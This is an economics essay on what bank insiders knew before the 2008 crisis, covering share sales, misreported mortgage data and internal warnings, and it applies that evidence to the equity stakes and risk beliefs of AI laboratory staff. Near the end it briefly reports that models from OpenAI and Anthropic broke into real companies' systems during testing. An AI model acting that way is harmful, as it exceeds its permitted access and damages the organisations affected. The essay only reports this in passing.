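Peydró and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in method. They studied about twice as many banks as Cziraki, concentrated on the top five executives and used the full range of bank returns instead of dividing banks into two groups. These differences might explain why Cziraki missed some early selling. They less easily explain why Peydró and colleagues found none in the later period, when Cziraki found the most. Peydró and colleagues' theory about the fear of prosecution predicts little selling before a crash, but Cziraki's results suggest otherwise.

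The dates support different accounts of what executives believed. Unusual selling in 2005 would mean that some executives had doubts while their banks were still expanding, which supports the incentives view. Selling that began only after house prices fell would fit the shared-error view better, since sincere optimists could have changed their minds as prices fell. The studies agree more closely on who sold than on when. In both, the difference in selling between banks with more and less exposure to housing was clearer among senior executives than among other insiders.

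Cziraki found that executives at exposed banks responded soon after prices turned. That is harder to reconcile with strong denial, which should have made them the slowest to respond to bad news, because they had the most to lose by admitting it. Some may still have underestimated the danger, since they kept most of their shares.

### Why the average chief executive still held on

These sales are consistent with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that the average bank chief executive kept his shares and lost a great deal of money on them. They began counting sales in January 2007, after most of the unusual selling that both Cziraki and Peydró's team describe. They also reported averages for all banks, which can hide differences between exposed banks and others. An executive can also sell much more than usual and still keep most of his shares. If a chief executive at an exposed bank sold 4 percent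 of his shares in a normal year and 13 percent in 2006, he would still have had 87 percent left.

A simple calculation shows how small a change of mind could explain such a sale. Suppose an executive with logarithmic utility divides his wealth between cash, which earns nothing, and his bank's shares. Over the next year the shares will gain a fraction *g* if the bank survives, and become worthless if it fails, which happens with probability *p*. The proportion of his wealth that he should hold in shares is

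*f* = 1 − *p* − *p*/*g*.

An executive who expects a gain of 10 percent and sees a 2 percent chance of failure should hold 78 percent of his wealth in shares. Selling 9 percent of those shares would make sense if he now put the chance of failure at about 2.6 percent. If he expected a gain of 40 percent, the same sale would make sense if his estimate of that chance rose from 2 percent to about 4.4 percent. If he expected a gain of 10 percent and put the chance of failure above about 9 percent, he should hold no shares at all.

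Real executives are less free to sell than this one, so some may have been more worried than their sales suggest. But a well-informed executive would have sold about this much if he had come to think his bank was somewhat riskier than its share price implied, even if he did not expect a disaster.

Peydró and colleagues found no sign that banks whose top executives had sold more shares went on to reduce their borrowing, real estate lending or dividends in 2006 or 2007. An executive who was only slightly worried might have seen no need to change the bank's strategy, found it hard to change quickly, or feared falling behind competitors that were still lending. On the less flattering incentives view, selling his own shares protected him from a loss, while making the bank safer would have cost him money if the boom continued.

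## What bankers knew about the quality of the loans

Loan files are stronger evidence against bankers than their homes or share sales. Many lenders and banks gave investors false information about the loans, and some had reports showing that the loans broke the firms' own rules, so it is hard to argue that they knew as little as their customers. But the files are much weaker evidence that bankers expected house prices to fall nationwide, because a banker can know that a borrower lied about his income and still expect him to repay.

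### How researchers found the false information

Banks selling mortgage securities told investors how much the borrowers owed relative to the value of their homes and whether they lived in them. Two research teams compared this information with independent records.

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked what banks told investors about the loans against credit bureau records. They looked for borrowers who didn't live in the house they had supposedly bought to live in, and for hidden second liens, which are additional loans secured on the same house. A borrower who takes out one loan for 80 percent of the price and another for 20 percent has none of his own money in the house, but an investor who knows only about the first loan will think the borrower put in 20 percent.

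Piskorski and colleagues found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 percent of loans. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. The problem appeared in securities sold by all the reputable firms, so a few rogue lenders cannot explain it.

In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) used public property records and a computer model that estimates house values to find hidden second liens, false claims that the borrower would live in the house, and inflated appraisals. About 48 percent of loans had at least one of these problems, and borrowers with those loans were 51 percent more likely to fall behind on payments.

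The 48 percent figure needs careful interpretation because most of it comes from appraisals. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin 2020), a later review of the research, reports that hidden second liens affected about 10 percent of loans and false occupancy claims about 7 percent. Even if no loan had both problems, together they would account for only about 17 percent of loans.

An appraisal can be too high without anyone having lied. Foote, Gerardi and Willen, who defend the shared-error view, made this objection in the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013) to an early draft by Griffin and Maturana, which counted an appraisal as inflated if a computer model's estimate was more than 10 percent lower. They compare appraisers and computer models to people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar.

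Later data allow a rough check of this objection. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that appraisals were 5 percent higher than the computer's estimates on average, and higher 60 percent of the time. If the differences follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 20 percent, so even unbiased appraisals would exceed the estimate by more than 10 percent about 31 percent of the time. With the 5 percent average bias, about 40 percent of appraisals would. A count based on the 10 percent rule would therefore include many innocent disagreements.

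The bias itself is harder to excuse, because an honest appraiser should sometimes conclude that a buyer is paying too much. Kruger and Maturana found that 45 percent of appraisals for home purchases exactly equaled the purchase price and that almost none were lower. Loans with high appraisals carried higher interest rates, which suggests that lenders noticed the extra risk. But high appraisals had almost no effect on the price of the securities, so investors apparently did not.

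### Deliberate deception or carelessness?

Hidden second liens are the clearest evidence that lenders knew that loans were being misreported. In two-thirds of the cases that Griffin and Maturana found, the same lender had made both loans, so it almost certainly knew about the second one. However, the staff who prepared the data for investors may not have been the ones who made that loan.

Griffin and Maturana also found that hidden second liens became much more common around a credit score of 620, which lenders often used to decide whether they could securitize a loan. This suggests that the prospect of selling a loan encouraged the misreporting.

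However, lenders also had false records of loans they kept. Yavas and Zhu, in *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, found second liens on over 27 percent of the loans that lenders kept and over 33 percent of those they securitized. More than 40 percent of these second liens were underreported. Lenders had no reason to deceive themselves, so some of the misreporting probably came from poor records or from borrowers who took out a second loan elsewhere.

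Borrowers probably made most of the false occupancy claims themselves, since these claims did not vary systematically between lenders. Griffin cites a study of one large bank in which low-income borrowers with little documentation also overstated their incomes by 20 to 25 percent. A bank that repeated a borrower's lie might not have known about it, but could have found out by checking.

Many banks had loans reviewed before buying them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published figures from Clayton Holdings, a company that did these reviews. Of the roughly 911,000 loans Clayton examined between January 2006 and June 2007, 54 percent met the guidelines, while 28 percent failed them and had no strengths to make up for it. The banks still accepted 39 percent of this last group, about 100,000 loans.

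Checking only a sample made the problem worse. Suppose a bank is buying 5,000 loans and has a random 500 of them reviewed. If 28 percent fail, it can reject those 140 loans and look careful. But the 4,500 unreviewed loans would include about 1,260 more failures, so 26 percent of the loans it buys would still be bad. A manager who saw the sample results could have worked this out. According to Griffin, banks ignored what their samples implied about the remaining loans and used the results to negotiate a lower price. They did not give the results to investors.

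Griffin concludes that banks committed fraud. He argues that they knew the loan information was false, that it mattered to investors and rating agencies, and that hiding the falsehoods was profitable. The banks also knew that rating agencies used the false information in their models, so they had reason to doubt the ratings.

Griffin relies heavily on settlements between the Justice Department and 11 banks, which covered more than 4,500 mortgage securities, or over 70 percent of the market by value. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on Société Générale, for example, concerns a deal of 3,797 subprime loans with an original face value of about $780 million. In these statements, banks acknowledged that they had accepted loans that broke the guidelines and ignored evidence of inflated appraisals. By his count, banks paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over mortgage fraud.

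The size of the settlements alone proves little about what bankers knew, since a bank may pay to avoid a trial. The detailed admissions are better evidence, but they describe what a bank knew as an institution and do not show that every manager who sold its securities had read the reports. Griffin also discloses an interest in the dispute. He owns one firm that consulted for the Justice Department on these matters and another that is a party to litigation against banks over mortgage fraud.

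It is also unlikely that a few employees hid the problem from their superiors. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana found that after the settlements, staff who had worked on mortgage securities kept their jobs and won promotions at about the same rate as their colleagues. This was true even of senior staff who had signed documents for the deals involved. Griffin thinks upper management did not punish them because the staff had followed its directions.

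### How much of the losses misreporting explains

Foote, Gerardi and Willen accept that misreporting happened but deny that it caused the crisis. In the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), they estimated its effect using figures from an early draft by Piskorski and colleagues, in which at most 15 percent of purchase loans were misreported and these were 1.6 times as likely to default. An investor who believed everything the bank told him would then have seen

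0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09

times as many defaults as he expected. If he had forecast that 8 percent of loans would default, the true figure would be 8.7 percent. But defaults on subprime loans made in 2006 came in about 40 percentage points above expectations.

Griffin and Maturana's higher figures do not change this conclusion much. If 48 percent of loans were misreported and these were 1.51 times as likely to default, defaults would be 1.24 times the forecast, or 10 percent instead of 8 percent. That is still far below the actual rate.

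The three economists also argue that investors were not naive. A buyer who knows that some used cars are bad, but not which ones, offers less for all of them. Investors could likewise have assumed that some of the loan data were false. They also based their forecasts on how earlier loans had performed. Those loans had false data too, so this method would have worked as long as misreporting did not become much more common.

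Misreporting on mortgages apparently did not get much worse before the crisis. In Griffin and Maturana's 2013 draft, false occupancy claims rose only from about 11 percent in 2002 to about 13 percent in 2006. Hidden second liens were less common in 2005 and 2006 than in 2003 and 2004, except in one quarter. Worse misreporting cannot easily explain why loans made in 2006 performed so much worse than those made in 2003.

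Griffin replies that investors were not charging for the risk. Piskorski and colleagues found that securities with more hidden second liens did not pay higher yields. This shows that investors could not tell which deals were worse, but they might still have discounted every deal a little, as the used-car argument implies. Griffin also points out that mortgage securities paid only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points more than comparable investments. He considers that far too little to cover the risk from misreporting and inflated ratings, and the extra yield might have compensated investors for how hard the securities were to sell.

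The calculation of 1.09 also understates the damage to CDOs. In the earlier example with independent defaults, raising each mortgage's chance of default by one percentage point made a CDO tranche far more likely to fail. Misreporting on the scale that Griffin and Maturana found could have increased the tranche's risk that much even without a crash.

Misreporting may also have helped cause the boom and the crash. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana compared zip codes by how much of their lending came from the lenders with the most hidden second liens. Where these lenders had a large share, house prices rose 60.9 percent from 2003 to 2006 and then fell 32.5 percent by 2010, compared with a rise of 25.9 percent and a fall of 5.4 percent where their share was small. If easy loans to people who could not afford them pushed up prices in the first group, a calculation that treats house prices as given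 understates the harm from misreporting.

Griffin acknowledges that these differences do not prove causation, since the worst lenders might have expanded where prices were already likely to rise. He also finds the timing puzzling, because hidden second liens at these lenders peaked in the first half of 2005, while their market share kept growing until late 2006. The effect of false data is hard to separate from that of reckless but honestly reported lending.

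### Warnings inside the firms

The Inquiry Commission wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions," in a passage that Cheng and colleagues quote. Many of those warnings were about loans. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, told the Commission he had found in mid-2006 that as many as 60 percent of the mortgages his division was buying and reselling were defective. Many lacked documents that Citigroup's policy required. He warned his superiors repeatedly and emailed top executives in November 2007.

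Bowen's warnings show that Citigroup had good reason to know it was buying bad loans. They are weaker evidence about house prices, because checking a loan file for proof of income reveals little about where prices are heading.

Staff at the rating agencies came closer to recognizing the danger of a nationwide fall in house prices. In documents from its settlement with the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged concern that the mortgage securities inside CDOs might fail together. It had developed and tested a new method to address this risk. One analyst complained that with higher correlations "our Aaa will be even harder to achieve." Standard & Poor's delayed a stricter CDO model partly because it feared losing business.

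These documents show that people at the agencies knew their models could be too generous and that commercial pressure influenced how they responded. Griffin says the documents do not imply that the agencies foresaw how house prices would fall. An analyst could think the correlation in her model was too low without expecting a crash in the next few years.

### Mozilo's doubts and the Bear Stearns acquittals

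In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued Angelo Mozilo, the former chief executive of Countrywide. It accused him and two colleagues of misleading investors about how risky the company's loans had become. It accused only Mozilo of insider trading.

The SEC's best evidence against Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chief executive, was his emails. In 2006 he described one type of subprime loan, which let people buy a home without a deposit, as toxic. That September he wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on how another type of loan would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell. Those loans let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debt grew. According to the SEC, Mozilo kept these doubts from investors, and from November 2006 to October 2007 he sold shares for about $139 million.

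Many of these sales were the mechanical ones described earlier. Mozilo sold under trading plans made in advance, so news on any particular day is less likely to have prompted a sale. But the SEC alleged that he already had private information about the loans when he set up the plans in late 2006, and a preset schedule is no defense if private information was the reason for starting it.

Mozilo settled in October 2010, days before the trial, without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty, return $45 million in alleged gains, and accept a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. No jury decided whether he had misled investors or traded on private information, and prosecutors never charged him with a crime.

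The emails are good evidence that Mozilo had serious doubts about some of Countrywide's loans. The email about flying blind is weaker evidence that he expected a crash, because he wrote only that he did not know what a fall in prices would do. Someone with that worry might well sell some of his shares. At the end of 2006 he still held equity worth about $321 million, which is hard to explain if he was sure that Countrywide would collapse.

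The case against Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin reached a jury. They managed two Bear Stearns hedge funds that collapsed in 2007 after investing heavily in subprime securities. Prosecutors accused them of reassuring investors that spring while privately fearing that the funds were in trouble. They also accused Cioffi of moving $2 million of his own money out of one of the funds.

In an April 2007 email, Tannin wrote that he and his fellow manager should close the funds if a new internal analysis of CDOs was even close to accurate. Days later, they told investors they were comfortable with the funds' position. The defense argued that the emails, read in full, showed two people trying to understand a confusing market. In November 2009, the jury acquitted both men of all charges. They later settled a civil case with the SEC without admitting wrongdoing.

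Their acquittal does not prove that they were sincere, because a juror who thought they had probably lied would still have had to acquit if there was reasonable doubt. Since Tannin wrote "if," his email is consistent both with believing the analysis and with being unsure whether to believe it. He wrote it after New Century had gone bankrupt, so it is weak evidence of what he expected during the boom.

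### The problem with quotable emails

Lawsuits produce a biased sample of what bankers wrote. Suppose 100 managers each send one email a week about the mortgage market for two years, and one email in 200 sounds gloomy because its writer had a bad day. A lawyer could then quote 52 gloomy emails even if none of the managers expected a crash.

Defense lawyers can pick the hopeful messages in the same way. Managers who know they are doing wrong may avoid writing anything down, so a lack of incriminating emails does not prove innocence. A random sample of messages from before the crash would be better evidence, especially if it included messages from people at firms that survived.

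Hindsight makes the bias worse. A lender might call any product that loses money "toxic", but after a crash the word sounds like a prediction. Clayton's reviews are more reliable than emails in this respect, because Clayton graded the loans before anyone knew how they would perform, and the published totals include the loans that passed.

### Why someone could know the loans were bad and not expect a crash

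Bad loans can look harmless while house prices are rising. Suppose a borrower buys a $200,000 house with a $160,000 loan and a second loan of $40,000, and the bank tells investors about only the first. A year later he loses his job. Selling the house costs 6 percent of its price, and a foreclosed house sells for 30 percent less than normal.

| | House price rises 8% | House price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
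| Value of the house | $216,000 | $180,000 |
| Left after a normal sale | $203,000 | $169,000 |
| If he has only the first loan | Sells and repays it | Sells and repays it |
| If he also has the hidden loan | Sells and repays both | Cannot repay both, so defaults |
| Investors' loss on the first loan because of the hidden one | $0 | $34,000 |

A banker who hides the second loan knows that the mortgage is worse than he has said, so he is deceiving investors whatever happens to house prices. But if he wrongly expects prices to rise by 8 percent, he may sincerely think that the deception will never cost them anything.

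Three beliefs are therefore easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

| What a banker might have believed | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| These loans are worse than investors think | Lenders hid their own second loans; banks accepted loans that had failed review | Lenders also had false records of loans they kept |
| Rising prices will cover most of the bad loans | Analysts in 2005 thought a large fall in prices unlikely | Some staff warned about the loans anyway |
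| House prices will soon crash nationwide | Some executives at exposed banks sold unusually large amounts of stock | Securitization agents kept buying homes; banks kept senior CDO tranches |

There is strong evidence that bankers knew the loans were bad, at least among the lenders and the staff who saw the loan reviews. This evidence supports the version of the incentives view in which bankers knew about the bad loans but expected someone else to own them, though it does not support full awareness.

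Griffin doubts that the first and third beliefs are so separate. He thinks banks were unlikely to have stayed optimistic about housing while seeing so many bad loans and rising defaults. A banker who knew that many people could buy homes only because of false paperwork had good reason to wonder what would happen to prices when those buyers left the market.

But experience could have taught bankers that misreporting did little harm. It was already common in 2002 and 2003, and loans from those years performed well because house prices kept rising. A manager who had worried about those loans might have concluded by 2005 that he had been too cautious. Managers also saw mainly their own firms' loans, while researchers needed years of work with nationwide records to link misreporting to local house prices.

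Griffin also questions whether home purchases reveal what the best-informed bankers believed. He argues that Cheng and colleagues studied mostly lower- and mid-level staff who did not see the full effect of the fraud, which is a fair criticism. His claim that the sample included people who worked on securities other than mortgages is less convincing, because Cheng and colleagues removed people who worked only on other kinds of loans.

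Griffin does not claim that top bankers foresaw the crash, and he says researchers have reached no clear consensus on whether they did. He says many banks lost money because they were betting against the lower tranches of subprime deals while holding senior CDO tranches that they thought were safe. They planned to sell the senior tranches after the bets paid off, but prices fell too quickly.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of senior tranches and has bought insurance that pays $100 million if some BBB tranches fail. Before the cost of the insurance, the bank gains $100 million if bad loans destroy only the BBB tranches, but loses $200 million overall if a nationwide crash also cuts the value of the senior tranches by 30 percent. This position makes sense for a banker who knows that many of the loans are bad but expects the damage to stay in the lower tranches. One who expected a nationwide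 crash would have sold the senior tranches first.

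## What the banking evidence implies for AI laboratories

Many people who work at AI laboratories say publicly that their technology could kill everyone, and many of them own fortunes in their employers' shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz used bank chief executives' shareholdings to judge whether the executives had expected a crash. Laboratory staff's shareholdings are very weak evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe, because a disaster that killed everyone would make cash as worthless as shares. The research on banks is more useful for working out which of the staff's other beliefs their pay might distort, and who should judge the risks.

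### How much the staff have at stake

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still preparing to list its shares in late 2026. It paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That was about six times what Google paid around the time it went public, after adjusting for inflation. The figure covers only one year, so people who have worked there longer may hold much more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no shares when those figures came out.

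Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). The seven founders had about $19.9 billion each.

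A few very large holdings raise the average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, that about 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and nearly 600 had more than $100 million. The typical employee therefore had somewhat over $10 million. These estimates measure what the shares were worth, not what anyone had sold.

Most of this wealth is very recent. The next table combines share prices from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, adjusted for a later split, with prices from the listing.

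| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Investment round | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | Investment round | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | Investment round | $25.91 |
| April 2026 | Organized sale by existing shareholders | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Investment round | $58.90 |
| November 18, 2026 | Public offering | $83.00 |
| November 23, 2026 | Market close | $87.64 |

The sellers in April included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Shares that sold for $1 million then were worth $3.2 million at the offering price. Bank executives also sold shares in good years to diversify, so neither their sales nor the April sale is a good guide to what the sellers expected.

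Since the listing, most employees have had little choice about keeping their shares. They could sell up to 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Restrictions on most of the rest last up to 180 days, and the founders must wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee with the average holding of $44 million could therefore have sold about $4.4 million on the first day, if all her shares had vested. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* says it is unclear how many employees sold shares that day.

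Many shareholders also plan to give money away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. Canelakes reports an estimate that they had pledged about $23 billion, roughly 9 percent of what staff held, when the share price was near $95. The founders have promised 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic told investors that these promises are voluntary and revocable.

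### Why keeping shares says little about extinction

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to sell a share and save the cash. Let *q* be the probability that AI kills everyone before she can spend it, *V* the value she expects the share to have if that doesn't happen, and *C* the price she can get today. Then

value of keeping = (1 − *q*) × *V*

value of selling = (1 − *q*) × *C*.

She should keep the share if *V* is greater than *C*. Her estimate of *q* makes no difference, because it reduces both values by the same proportion. How much she dislikes risk doesn't matter either, because the two choices differ only in the futures where she is alive.

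A banker worried about his bank is in a different position, because its failure would destroy his shares but not his savings. The table compares the two positions for a share that sells for $88 today and its owner expects to be worth $110 if there is no disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Keeping the share, in both cases | Selling, if the disaster is a bank failure | Selling, if the disaster is extinction |
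|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $110 | $88 | $88 |
| 10% | $99 | $88 | $79 |
| 20% | $88 | $88 | $70 |
| 50% | $55 | $88 | $44 |

A banker who cares only about his average payoff should sell once he thinks the chance of failure is above 20 percent, but the laboratory employee should keep her share even at 50 percent.

Suppose a less extreme catastrophe would leave cash with half its value and shares with none. The employee should then sell once she puts the chance of that catastrophe above one in three. Keeping her shares is therefore some evidence about whether she expects a severe but survivable disaster, though the evidence is weaker the worse the disaster would be.

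Her choice to keep or sell the share is better evidence of what she thinks about ordinary business risks. Suppose she also thinks there is a probability *a* that the company fails but the world survives, perhaps because a rival overtakes it or a government stops it from training new models. Keeping the share is then worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*V*. The first factor still cancels, but the second does not, so she should sell if *a* is above 20 percent. Employees who keep shares they are free to sell probably expect the company to do well, but they may still think it has a substantial chance of killing them.

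A market value of $1.5 trillion also does not show that outside investors consider human extinction unlikely, since an investor who feared it would gain nothing by holding cash instead.

### What spending and saving could reveal

The cancellation holds only if the person who sells a share saves the cash. If she spends it now, she gets the benefit for certain, while saved money is useful only if she survives. People who expect a catastrophe should therefore spend more and save less, so their spending and saving could reveal more about *q* than their shares do.

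But the effect is small unless *q* is large. Take an employee with logarithmic utility and $4 million to spread over two equal periods of her life, with no interest. A catastrophe may come between the two, and she should spend

1 / (2 − *q*)

of her money in the first. That is $2 million if she sees no danger, $2.1 million if *q* is 10 percent and $2.7 million if it is 50 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so it should affect her saving about as much as a little extra impatience, as if she valued spending next year 1 percent less than spending this year. It would be very hard to detect that among people whose shares had risen to more than 15 times their earlier value in 20 months.

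Home purchases are even harder to interpret, because the same purchase could suit an optimist or a pessimist. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Mints Millionaires* summarizes a New York Times report that some Anthropic employees began buying homes months before the listing, with their expected shareholdings as financial backing. Buying a house outright means paying now for decades of use, which should appeal less to someone expecting a catastrophe. But a buyer with a large mortgage moves in now and makes most of the payments later, in years a pessimist may not expect to see.

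These purchases suggest confidence in the company. A buyer who relied on her Anthropic shares before she could freely sell them presumably expected the price to hold up. House prices in San Francisco may also fall if the AI boom ends, so she was adding to a risk she already had. Similarly, securitization agents bought more housing while their jobs depended on the housing market, though the evidence about them came from a systematic sample, while the evidence here comes from a news report about some employees.

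NDTV also describes employees as more interested in family homes, furniture and helping relatives than in sports cars. Someone who expected to live only a few more years might spend more freely, but she might also want a quiet life with her family.

Charitable giving may be more revealing. A donor who thinks that AI is dangerous and that her money could reduce the danger should give it away soon, because a gift made after a catastrophe cannot help prevent it. But many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. After that, the speed at which the money reaches working charities would be informative, because it could sit for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. A delay would have other explanations too, since finding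 good uses for billions of dollars takes time.

### What insiders say, and what it costs them

Statements by laboratory staff are much more direct evidence of what they believe than their finances are. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues then supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in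 a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

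Some outsiders suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and his departure from Anthropic makes his denial easier to believe. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company too.

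Giving up shares is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who was only trying to promote Anthropic would have had little reason to do it. But it doesn't measure *q*, because the more likely a person thinks he is to die before he can spend the money, the less he gives up by leaving.

The motives of the employees who stayed are harder to infer. IBTimes UK quotes Andrew Benson as saying that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by going. Some may stay because they think they can make AI safer from the inside, and others because leaving is expensive. Employees who sign a letter with 1,300 colleagues give up far less than they would by resigning, and a general agreement to slow down would not put any one company behind its rivals.

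Anthropic seems to worry about its employees' motives as well. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes an interview question about how candidates would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he would not be happy. The question may put off people who care only about money, but a candidate can easily give the answer the company wants. Some candidates reportedly spent more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

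Company statements deserve more caution than personal ones. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies that go public routinely disclose many risks, partly because investors can sue over what they leave out. But Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

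If pay led laboratory staff to dismiss the danger of AI, they should give lower estimates of it than equally knowledgeable outsiders. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

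Hubinger's estimate is not low by that standard, but this compares one man in 2026 with a survey from four years earlier. A better test would be to ask laboratory staff and outsiders the same question on the same day. Researchers would also need to find out what the staff thought before they were hired, because people worried about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic.

### Where the optimism might be

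The table compares bank insiders with laboratory staff. The last column separates what sources report from what is only an inference.

| | Bank insiders before 2008 | Laboratory staff in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Some warned colleagues about bad loans; few warned of a nationwide crash | Many say publicly that AI could kill everyone | Reported |
| Freedom to sell shares | Chief executives could sell most of theirs | Anthropic staff cannot sell most of theirs until 2027 | Reported |
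| Cash after the disaster | Keeps its value | Worthless if everyone dies | Inference |
| Who bears the loss | Shareholders, creditors, taxpayers and borrowers | Potentially everyone, including the staff | Inference |
| Past experience | A short record of rising house prices | No earlier case to learn from | Inference |
| Likely subject of any false optimism | House prices | The company's own role and safeguards | Inference, with some support from Coxon |

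The two groups differ sharply on the first row. A securitization agent could do his job comfortably only if he thought house prices would hold up, whereas a laboratory employee can say that AI might kill everyone and still keep working there, provided she also believes that her company should be the one to build it.

If pay distorts beliefs at laboratories, it is more likely to affect that second belief. Her shares lose value if the company stops building more powerful models, so she has a financial reason to believe that rivals would be more reckless, that nobody can stop the race and that her own company's safeguards will be good enough. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first," believing that no rival would act as responsibly. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help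 justify pressing ahead.

All of these beliefs may be true. Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. But people at several companies cannot all be right that theirs is the most responsible, and none of them has a financial reason to find out that their own company isn't.

The listing gave Anthropic's leaders a similar reason for optimism. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company presented its public offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve. It might, because a company with more cash can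 better afford to wait, but Anthropic also has public shareholders who will lose money if it does.

Anthropic's donation rules would allow a fairly good test of whether money affects these beliefs. Employees whose offer letters came before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Employees with later offers can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. For someone with 100 vested shares who pledges the maximum, the results are as follows.

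| | Offer before May 17, 2024 | Offer on or after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee gives | 50 | 25 |
| Shares the company adds | 150 | 25 |
| Total for charity | 200 | 50 |
| Shares the employee keeps | 50 | 75 |

People who received offers just before and just after the cutoff should otherwise be similar, but the first group can direct four times as much stock to charities they care about. Researchers could confidentially ask both groups how safe Anthropic's models are and whether the company should slow down. If the first group were more optimistic, innocent error would not easily explain the difference. If the groups agreed, that would suggest the charitable stake makes little difference, but would not rule out an effect of the shares that both groups keep.

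### What would help depends on what has gone wrong

If insiders are knowingly gambling, the usual remedy is to make them wait longer for their money, as Bebchuk proposed for bankers' bonuses. A laboratory could also cancel unvested shares after a serious accident. This might discourage carelessness that leads to cyberattacks like the recent ones in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during testing.

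Deferring pay and letting the company take it back would do little to discourage employees from risking extinction. Suppose an employee values her life with her present wealth at 100, life with a fortune at 110, and death at 0. If building a more powerful model would make her rich but might kill everyone, it looks worthwhile to her as long as the chance of death is below about 9 percent. Someone outside the company whose life the model would improve from 100 to 101 should accept no more than about a 1 percent chance. Delaying the fortune by ten years would not bring these two limits much closer together, because the employee still collects it if she survives, and if she doesn't, the company has nothing to take back.

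On the incentives view, AI laboratories resemble banks mainly in that insiders get an unusually large share of the gain while outsiders bear most of the loss. But a banker could lose his bank and still keep the money he had cashed out, whereas a laboratory employee risks her own life along with everyone else's, which should make her more careful. The gap between insiders and outsiders would also be smaller if AI cured diseases and so benefited outsiders much more than in the example.

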